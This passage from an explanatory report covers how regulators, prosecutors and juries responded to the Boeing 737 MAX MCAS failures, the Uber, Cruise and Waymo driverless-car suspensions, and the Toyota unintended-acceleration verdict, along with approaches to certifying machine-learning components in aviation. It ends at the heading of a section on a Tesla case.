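Other requirements came from reviews that went beyond the accidents. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole system, they found a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabiliser and would require a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops incorrect stabiliser commands from the flight control computers. Like the Therac-25's independent shutdown circuit, it guards against faults whose causes nobody has identified. EASA's review also covered the risk that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser, and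 Boeing separated the wires.

The regulators also needed evidence about pilots, which they could not get by studying the code. They put airline crews in simulators, revised or added eight emergency procedures and required new training. EASA's own crews found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed readings created too much work. The revised version lets pilots silence the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It had stayed on for most of the Ethiopian flight. The results of several other simulated failures did not match Boeing's technical documents.

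When EASA was not satisfied with the evidence, it could restrict the aircraft instead of waiting for a better explanation. Boeing had not done suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect approaches that require especially precise navigation. EASA ran its own tests, and the results did not fully meet its objective, so it let the aircraft return to service but prohibited those approaches.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The agency made every decision about whether the changes met its rules, delegating none to Boeing. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021 and required each one to fly without passengers before it returned to service.

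EASA said that understanding the causes of the accidents had made this work possible. It proceeded before Ethiopian investigators had finished, because it judged that their interim report gave it enough technical understanding. That report described the aircraft's systems in detail but did not analyse the accident.

Knowing the mechanism was enough to correct MCAS, but EASA needed the organisational explanation to see that it should check other systems too. Boeing had not adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. It had also rated an unintended MCAS command as a "major" failure, a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed it to analyse the system less rigorously. If Boeing had misjudged MCAS in this way, it might have misjudged other systems. EASA extended its review to the autopilot, displays and other flight-control functions, and concluded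 that the problems with Boeing's methods were "not an isolated case".

### Why investigators do not assign blame

The Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations followed Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets international standards for investigating accidents. Investigations under Annex 13 aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots, mechanics and engineers are more likely to speak openly to investigators who are not building a case against them.

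US law (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)) prohibits anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. That report contains the board's conclusions about the probable cause. The board's regulations allow parties to use its investigators' factual reports, which are separate. A family's lawyers can use the board's explanation to learn where to look, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. The statute applies to the board's own reports, and the board only assisted in the two 737 MAX investigations.

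### What prosecutors and families obtained

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts in an agreement that deferred the prosecution, according to the case history in the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

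In one sentence, the court attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Unlike the FAA, it did not mention the sensor. Both accounts can be true, but the court's is the one that matters for a fraud charge, because it connects the deaths with information that Boeing had withheld.

In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the trial judge did not approve the deal, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge. According to Fortune, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

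The judge dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, but the court refused on 31 March 2026. It ruled that the department had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court declined to rehear the matter, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

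Most of the families settled their civil claims on undisclosed terms. A Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American who died on the Ethiopian flight. In August, another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born engineer with the UN World Food Programme, as CP24 reported in *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had wanted a jury's decision rather than a payment directly from Boeing.

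At that trial she heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, which she had never before heard it do in a public courtroom (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Once a company has accepted responsibility, the family does not have to prove how its software failed, and the remaining dispute is over how much the company owes them for their loss. Boeing had already accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in a court agreement with the families in November 2021, a year after the FAA published its account of the mechanism. The verdicts therefore cannot show how the families would have fared if nobody had been able to explain the crash.

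### Approving software that learns from data

Engineers had written MCAS as explicit rules, so they could find the rule that reset the system when a pilot released the trim switch, remove it and predict the result. Boeing also had to show that it could trace the aircraft's design requirements to its software requirements and back. A neural network has no such rule to remove, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a design requirement.

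Some of the 737 MAX safeguards would still work with a learned component. A sensor comparison checks the component's input, and a command limit restricts its output, regardless of how the component works internally. These safeguards would not show that the component behaves well within those limits.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning set out a way to address this, called "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test whether the trained model still works with new data and small disturbances. EASA also wants explanations suited to different people. Pilots need information they can use during a flight, while developers, regulators and accident investigators need to examine how the system produced its results. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory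 proposal for AI in aviation, which is meant to fit the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Engineers can test the first kind as a fixed version, much as they tested the revised MCAS. A system that keeps learning may change after the tests, so the FAA would need assurance that continues for as long as the system is in service.

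Testing and controls on training data may be enough for a regulator to approve an aircraft component that uses machine learning. If the component later caused a crash, the regulator could ground the aircraft as quickly as China grounded the 737 MAX in 2019. Lifting the ban would be harder than it was for the MAX, because the developer might have a retrained network that passes every new test but be unable to explain why the old tests missed the fault. Officials who suspend driverless cars already have to make similar decisions.

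## How officials suspended driverless cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Officials suspended driverless cars from Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 before anyone had published a full explanation of how the software went wrong. Arizona's governor relied on a police video when suspending Uber. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise after learning that the company had given an incomplete account of an accident. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways after a run of similar incidents, and that ban was still in force at the end of November 2026.

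### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Most of the decisions about Uber came before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full explanation of the crash.

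| Date | Action | Explanation then available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2018 | Uber stops testing on public roads in all its locations | Uber's own logs |
| 26 March 2018 | Arizona's governor suspends Uber's tests in the state | Police video from inside and outside the car |
| By 29 March 2018 | Uber settles with Herzberg's husband and daughter | The same video, as far as the public knew |
| 24 May 2018 | The NTSB publishes preliminary findings | A short account of detection and braking |
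| 20 December 2018 | Uber resumes tests in Pittsburgh | Uber's internal review and an external one |
| March 2019 | A county prosecutor decides not to charge Uber | The police investigation |
| 19 November 2019 | The NTSB adopts its full report | A reconstruction of the last seconds and of Uber's safety practices |

Governor Doug Ducey wrote to Uber that he had found the video "disturbing and alarming", according to FOX 5 NY's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*. But the video was misleading about visibility. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Herzberg becomes visible in the recordings only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the recordings suggested, and a police officer driving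 the same car slowly towards the site spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

The video therefore made the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Ducey suspended Uber anyway, so a better explanation would only have given him more reason to do so. That explanation might have mattered more to Herzberg's family, who settled on undisclosed terms before the public knew that the car had detected her more than five seconds before hitting her.

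According to the preliminary findings, the car could not make an emergency stop on its own. Uber said it did not enable emergency braking under computer control because it wanted to avoid erratic driving, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The full report showed that the system could in fact brake fairly hard, but only under conditions that this crash did not meet.

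### The last six seconds

The car observed the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object and used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It could refine a prediction using the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new.

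Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, but it never did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
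| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the left lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It expected the operator to take over during that time, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

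Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² and could not increase faster than 5 m/s³. Even without the delay, the car would have needed

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

to reach its maximum permitted braking, and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within these limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

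The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, replicated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

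Investigators reconstructed all of this from the car's logs, its cameras and information about the system's design. They did not study the internals of any neural network or explain why the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. The NTSB noted only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

Uber could make most of its repairs without that explanation. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. As with the Airbus A330, the repairs were designed to stop a fault from causing harm, and the origin of the fault remained unexplained. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds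 before the original impact and braked in time. This result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber's engineers had known the details of this crash for months. Keeping earlier positions protects people more generally, because it helps with any object whose label changes.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television programme streamed on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

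But Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and their attention tends to drift as the machine improves. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager working solely on the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB attributed the poor supervision and weak risk assessment to Uber's inadequate safety culture, and also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight.

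Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The evidence against her was phone records and video, and an account of the labelling errors would not have changed what she was doing at the time. That account and the NTSB's organisational findings could have supported a case against Uber, but the prosecutor had decided eight months before the NTSB published the findings. In a later case about Tesla's Autopilot, a Florida jury divided the blame between a distracted driver and the manufacturer.

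Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania, not Arizona. Each car carried two employees and drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. By then, Uber had published a safety plan and begun to monitor its operators' attention in real time. Arizona had suspended Uber with a letter, but the state had no procedure for deciding whether a company's cars were safe enough to test. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts assess each application. By November 2019, Arizona had not created such a process. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another driverless-vehicle developer, in December 2020.

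### Why Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi (robotaxi) operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The human driver fled. The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

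Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*, Cruise did not show officials the footage of the second movement or tell them it had happened. They heard about it from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The DMV obtained a complete copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

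The California DMV suspended Cruise over both safety and honesty. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a rule about vehicles that are "not safe for the public's operation," another about manufacturers that misrepresent safety information, and two about unreasonable or immediate risk to the public.

The timing suggests that Cruise's silence mattered, but the dates alone cannot separate its effect from that of a new safety concern. On 3 October the DMV knew that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, and it let the company keep operating. Three weeks later it suspended the whole driverless fleet. In between, it had learned that the robotaxi drove off with the pedestrian underneath it, which is much more dangerous than stopping after an unavoidable collision. That discovery gave the DMV both a new safety problem and a reason to distrust Cruise.

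The scope of the order also suggests that the DMV acted at least partly because of how the cars behaved without a safety driver. It let Cruise keep its permit for tests with a human safety driver, who could keep the car stationary after a collision. The department would have had little reason to make that exception if it had acted only to punish dishonesty. Cruise probably lost its other permits over the failure, but its lack of candour made a narrower restriction harder to justify. The DMV depended on the company to tell it what the cars had done, and it could no longer be sure that the next account would be complete.

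Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the car. Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show officials the dragging in meetings, without describing it in words, and that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video. The firm did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

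Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car, and Cruise had designed the car to pull over after such a collision rather than stay where it was. This finding told engineers enough about the fault to repair it, and Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to keep them stationary after similar collisions. But knowing the cause would not have given the DMV a reason to act sooner. The department lacked even a complete record of what the car had done.

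The penalties that followed all concerned information Cruise had withheld. It agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

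### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has had repeated trouble with stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to wait while a bus loads or unloads children with its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report showed a Waymo robotaxi passing a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The investigation notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, covered an estimated 2,000 vehicles.

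Texas officials then counted at least 19 times that Waymo robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A recall of this kind is usually a software update. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, wrote that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

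On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was loading pupils, as the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. Waymo's cars can get help from remote workers, and investigators reported that an error in this assistance had let the car pass, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). If these preliminary findings hold, changing the driving software would not fully fix the problem. Waymo would also have to change the instructions and training it gives its remote staff, and studying the car's neural networks would not have revealed that.

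The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, Talk1370 reported. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the cars had not hit anyone in these incidents, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded to the criticism by saying he was confident that they were safer around school buses than human drivers. By then the Austin school district had recorded about two dozen incidents. In the same month, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school.

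### California's freeway ban

Waymo tried to fix its cars' behaviour around freeway construction before California intervened. Its robotaxis drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, and the company paused freeway rides in several cities. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

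On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

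The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, but did not offer a theory of what was wrong with the software. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incursions had come after earlier restrictions and corrective action. The DMV had better evidence of a pattern than China did when it grounded the 737 MAX, because the incidents were more numerous and had continued after an attempted repair.

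Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that one recall still had no fix.

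It is unclear how well Waymo's most recent update worked. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the recall notice lists at least eight incursions between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins adds that three cars entered a lane closed with cones a few days after the update. The update did not solve the problem if these were different cars from the ones on Route 101. If they were the same cars, the DMV dates the incident to the day before the update, so it is not evidence that the update failed.

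The ban is a partial answer to the question Thomas asked Ladkin in 2017, about whether to withdraw the licence from one copy of the software or from every copy. California restricted every copy, but only on the type of road where the incidents had occurred. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The DMV didn't need to know why the cars had failed to limit the ban in this way, because it knew where they had failed.

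### Crash statistics as a substitute for explanation

Waymo's main argument for its cars is their safety record. Potter reports that, by the company's figures, they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the injury figure came from more than 270 million driverless miles.

As Thomas had pointed out, a record like this is a strong argument against removing the cars altogether. People can count injuries without understanding a neural network, and passengers already accept human drivers without studying their brains.

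An average says much less about a rare situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed freeway lanes make up one mile in every 100,000, and that a robotaxi is ten times as likely as a human driver to injure someone there. Suppose too that it is 82% safer everywhere else, and that human drivers face the same risk per mile on both kinds of road. Its injury rate as a fraction of the human rate would be

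0.99999 × 0.18 + 0.00001 × 10 ≈ 0.1801

Waymo told ABC News that the incidents behind the freeway ban had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The incidents therefore did not add to Waymo's count of injury crashes, although the DMV considered them an imminent hazard. Waymo could still report 82% fewer injuries, and construction workers would not learn of the hazard from that figure.

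Deaths are also too infrequent for a quick comparison. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive n miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it did better, where

e^(−n / 100,000,000) = 0.05, so n ≈ 300 million miles

A company that changes its software substantially along the way also has to argue that the miles driven with the old version still count.

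A driving record can reveal little about a specific weakness in the software, as Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all its locations, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of these, and the test car had struck another vehicle in only two. These numbers also reflected the work of human operators, who could take over when the software made a mistake. Nobody could have learned from them that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Anyone who had read the design with a pedestrian in mind could have found that flaw before the crash.

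### What California wants before Waymo returns

The DMV has told Waymo to provide enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, ABC News reported. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, and the department has set no timetable. It treated Cruise similarly in 2023, when it told the company how to apply for reinstatement but set no end date for the suspension.

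None of these published conditions requires Waymo to explain how its neural networks work. The company could try to meet them with tests, as long as the tests include closures unlike those where its cars have already failed. But the problem returned after one round of corrections, so the DMV has good reason to ask why those corrections did not fix it.

The recall notice, as Wilkins quotes it, describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. These could be separate faults. A car may not recognise a row of cones as a closure, or it may recognise the closure and still plan a route through it. Logs like those Uber gave the NTSB should show which happened. If the planning was at fault, engineers can correct it much as Uber did and test the new rule directly. If the cars did not recognise the closures, Waymo can retrain them on more examples, but the DMV would then have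 to judge whether the cars could recognise closed lanes in general or only those resembling the new examples. A study of the network's internals could help the DMV decide, if it could identify the features that the cars rely on.

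## How juries decided against Toyota and Tesla

In 2013 a jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash, and in 2025 another jury held Tesla partly liable for one. Neither jury had a complete account of what had happened inside the car's software. Experts showed that a fault could have held the Toyota's throttle open, but they did not show that it had. The case against Tesla rested mostly on safety features that the company had left out. A court has to rule on the evidence the two sides bring, and a claimant who cannot prove enough gets nothing, whereas a regulator can suspend a system it has doubts about and wait for better evidence.

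### What a claimant has to prove

In a US product liability case, the claimant must generally prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and what harm resulted. The standard is the balance of probabilities, so a jury should accept a claim even if it finds it only slightly more likely to be true than false.

State law determines what counts as a defect. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out the two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, the jury must judge the design by what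 engineers knew when the company made the product. A manufacturer can also be liable for inadequate warnings, unless the danger was obvious or already known.

A claimant can meet these tests without explaining the mechanism behind a failure, but usually needs to show that the harm would not have happened without the defect. In March 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the father of a teenager who had died in a Tesla. The father blamed the lack of a fire retardant in the car's batteries, but the court found no evidence that a retardant would have saved the teenager (Konnath, 2025, *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal*).

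### NASA's search for an electronic cause

Toyota introduced electronic throttle control on the 2002 Camry. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the new system, sensors measured the pedal's position and a computer set how far a motor opened the throttle.

Some Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million US vehicles because the accelerator pedal could stick or a floor mat could trap it. Congress wanted to know whether the electronics could also be at fault, and NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate.

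NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. Its engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools and tested six vehicles bought from owners who had complained. They identified two hypothetical ways the throttle could open without leaving a fault code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, with precise resistances and the right timing, would together imitate a pressed pedal. In the other, the main processor would malfunction and open the throttle while still running the engine normally, and its monitoring system would not detect the fault.

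The engineers found a short circuit in one owner's pedal, where a thin crystal of tin had grown between two contacts. This could have been the first of the two electrical faults. But warranty records did not show the pattern of fault codes the engineers would have expected if such faults were common. They also found no path in the software that would produce the other malfunction.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the wide throttle openings that drivers had described, but added that its failure to find proof of such a fault "does not mean it could not occur". Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles, so a few test cars were unlikely to reproduce it by chance. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before an event, and nobody could recover the software's state afterwards. The complaints were not good evidence of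 an electronic fault either, because they increased with publicity but did not consistently increase when Toyota introduced the new throttle.

When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the study in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out NASA's qualification and said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

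### The failure that experts described in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when the car sped up. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks 150 and 25 feet long, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). The car hit an embankment, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, and injuring Bookout, who spent five months recovering. Toyota blamed Bookout for the crash.

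Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over unintended acceleration, but none of those claimants had alleged the kind of software defect at issue in Bookout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). The Bookout jury was the first to hear extensive testimony from experts in embedded software, which is built into machines such as cars (Yoshida, 2013, *Toyota Case*).

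One of these experts, Michael Barr, described a possible failure in his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. The main processor ran 24 programs called tasks, all of which were meant to run continuously. One of them, known in court as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle, and another drove the throttle motor to that position. The operating system recorded in memory which tasks were active, and a task could stop if a single bit of that record changed.

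If Task X stopped, the motor task could hold the throttle at its last calculated position, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would make no difference. Toyota had also put the main processor's fail-safe modes in Task X, so they would stop too. A watchdog was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped working, but it could not detect the loss of most tasks. In one test, engineers stopped Task X in a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph. The car reached more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds.

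Barr also argued that NASA had relied on false information about how well the software protected its memory. Toyota had told NASA the main processor's memory had error correction, but the 2005 Camry did not have it. NASA believed the software kept duplicates of all its critical values, but Barr found no duplicate of the throttle command. Toyota had also told NASA the software used at most 41% of its stack, the memory that holds a program's unfinished work. Barr put the maximum at 94%, not counting functions that call themselves. A stack overflow could overwrite the operating system's record of active tasks.

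No one could test every combination of stopped tasks. Each of the 24 could be running or stopped, which gives

2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million combinations

Each task could also stop at a different point in its work or while the driver was doing something different.

### What the evidence left open

Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. Restarting the car cleared any sign of a stopped task, and Toyota's software did not log such errors. He argued by elimination that Task X had more likely than not stopped running. Another expert thought the car would have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. Photographs showed no trapped pedal, and inspections had found no mechanical problem.

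Barr's own test results posed a problem for this theory. A second processor cut the engine's power if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had stopped, so it should have saved Bookout if she moved her foot to the brake after the failure. If she was already braking when Task X stopped, the fault could have persisted, but the throttle would normally have been closed. Barr replied that a single memory error could both stop the task and open the throttle, and that the check was not fully reliable. He added that many drivers who pump the brake never release it fully. All of this is possible, but it requires more to go wrong than one flipped bit.

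Engineers on the System Safety mailing list disagreed about the case in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*. Heath Raftery (2013) thought Barr had rightly convinced the court that Toyota's software development was poor, but had then led the jury to assume that the bugs could have caused the accident. He found it hard to see how the cruise-control test was relevant. He also wrote that the crash recorder showed the driver pressing the accelerator and not the brake, and Ladkin asked him for the source. NASA stated that this model's recorder stored no data from before an event, which is a reason to doubt Raftery's claim.

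The skid marks mattered a great deal. "Toyota just couldn't explain those away," the claimants' lawyer, Graham Esdale, told Safety Research & Strategies. But a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may also pull the parking brake when the car fails to slow down. The marks from the rear tyres show that the parking brake was on, but they do not prove which pedal the driver was pressing.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Suppose that drivers' pedal errors cause 50 crashes of this type for every one that software causes. Suppose too that the physical evidence is 100 times as likely if the software failed as if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The odds that software caused the crash are then

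(1 / 50) × 100 = 2, or a probability of about 67%

If the physical evidence is only ten times as likely, the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to about 17%. Toyota would lose under the first assumption and win under the second. NASA had found that nobody could accurately estimate how often pedal errors caused such events, so the jury also had no reliable figure for the starting odds.

Much of the remaining testimony was about how Toyota wrote its software. NASA had checked parts of the code against 35 of the car industry's programming rules and found 7,134 violations. Barr checked the code against a fuller set and found 81,514. Koopman, the software safety specialist who later criticised Waymo's recall, testified that Toyota had not met accepted practice for safety-critical systems. This organisational evidence could show that Toyota had been careless and that errors were likely, but not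 that an error had occurred on that road in 2007.

### The verdict and the settlements

On 24 October 2013 the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million in compensation to Bookout and Schwarz's family. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* records that the jurors found for Bookout on product liability but rejected her claim of deceit. They found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, but not with malice. The finding of recklessness allowed them to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, but Toyota settled within hours, before they could decide on the amount.

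Toyota had already paid about $1.6 billion to settle separate claims over the lost value of its cars, according to Claims Journal (2013). Barr credited that settlement to the first round of expert reports, in an account included in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). In December 2013, two months after the verdict, Toyota entered a joint process to settle several hundred remaining injury cases.

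In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a federal criminal charge of wire fraud. Prosecutors said it had misled the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals, and they did not allege a software defect. Like the cases against Boeing and Cruise, this one concerned what the company had disclosed, which prosecutors could investigate without knowing how the software worked.

### The crash and the missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

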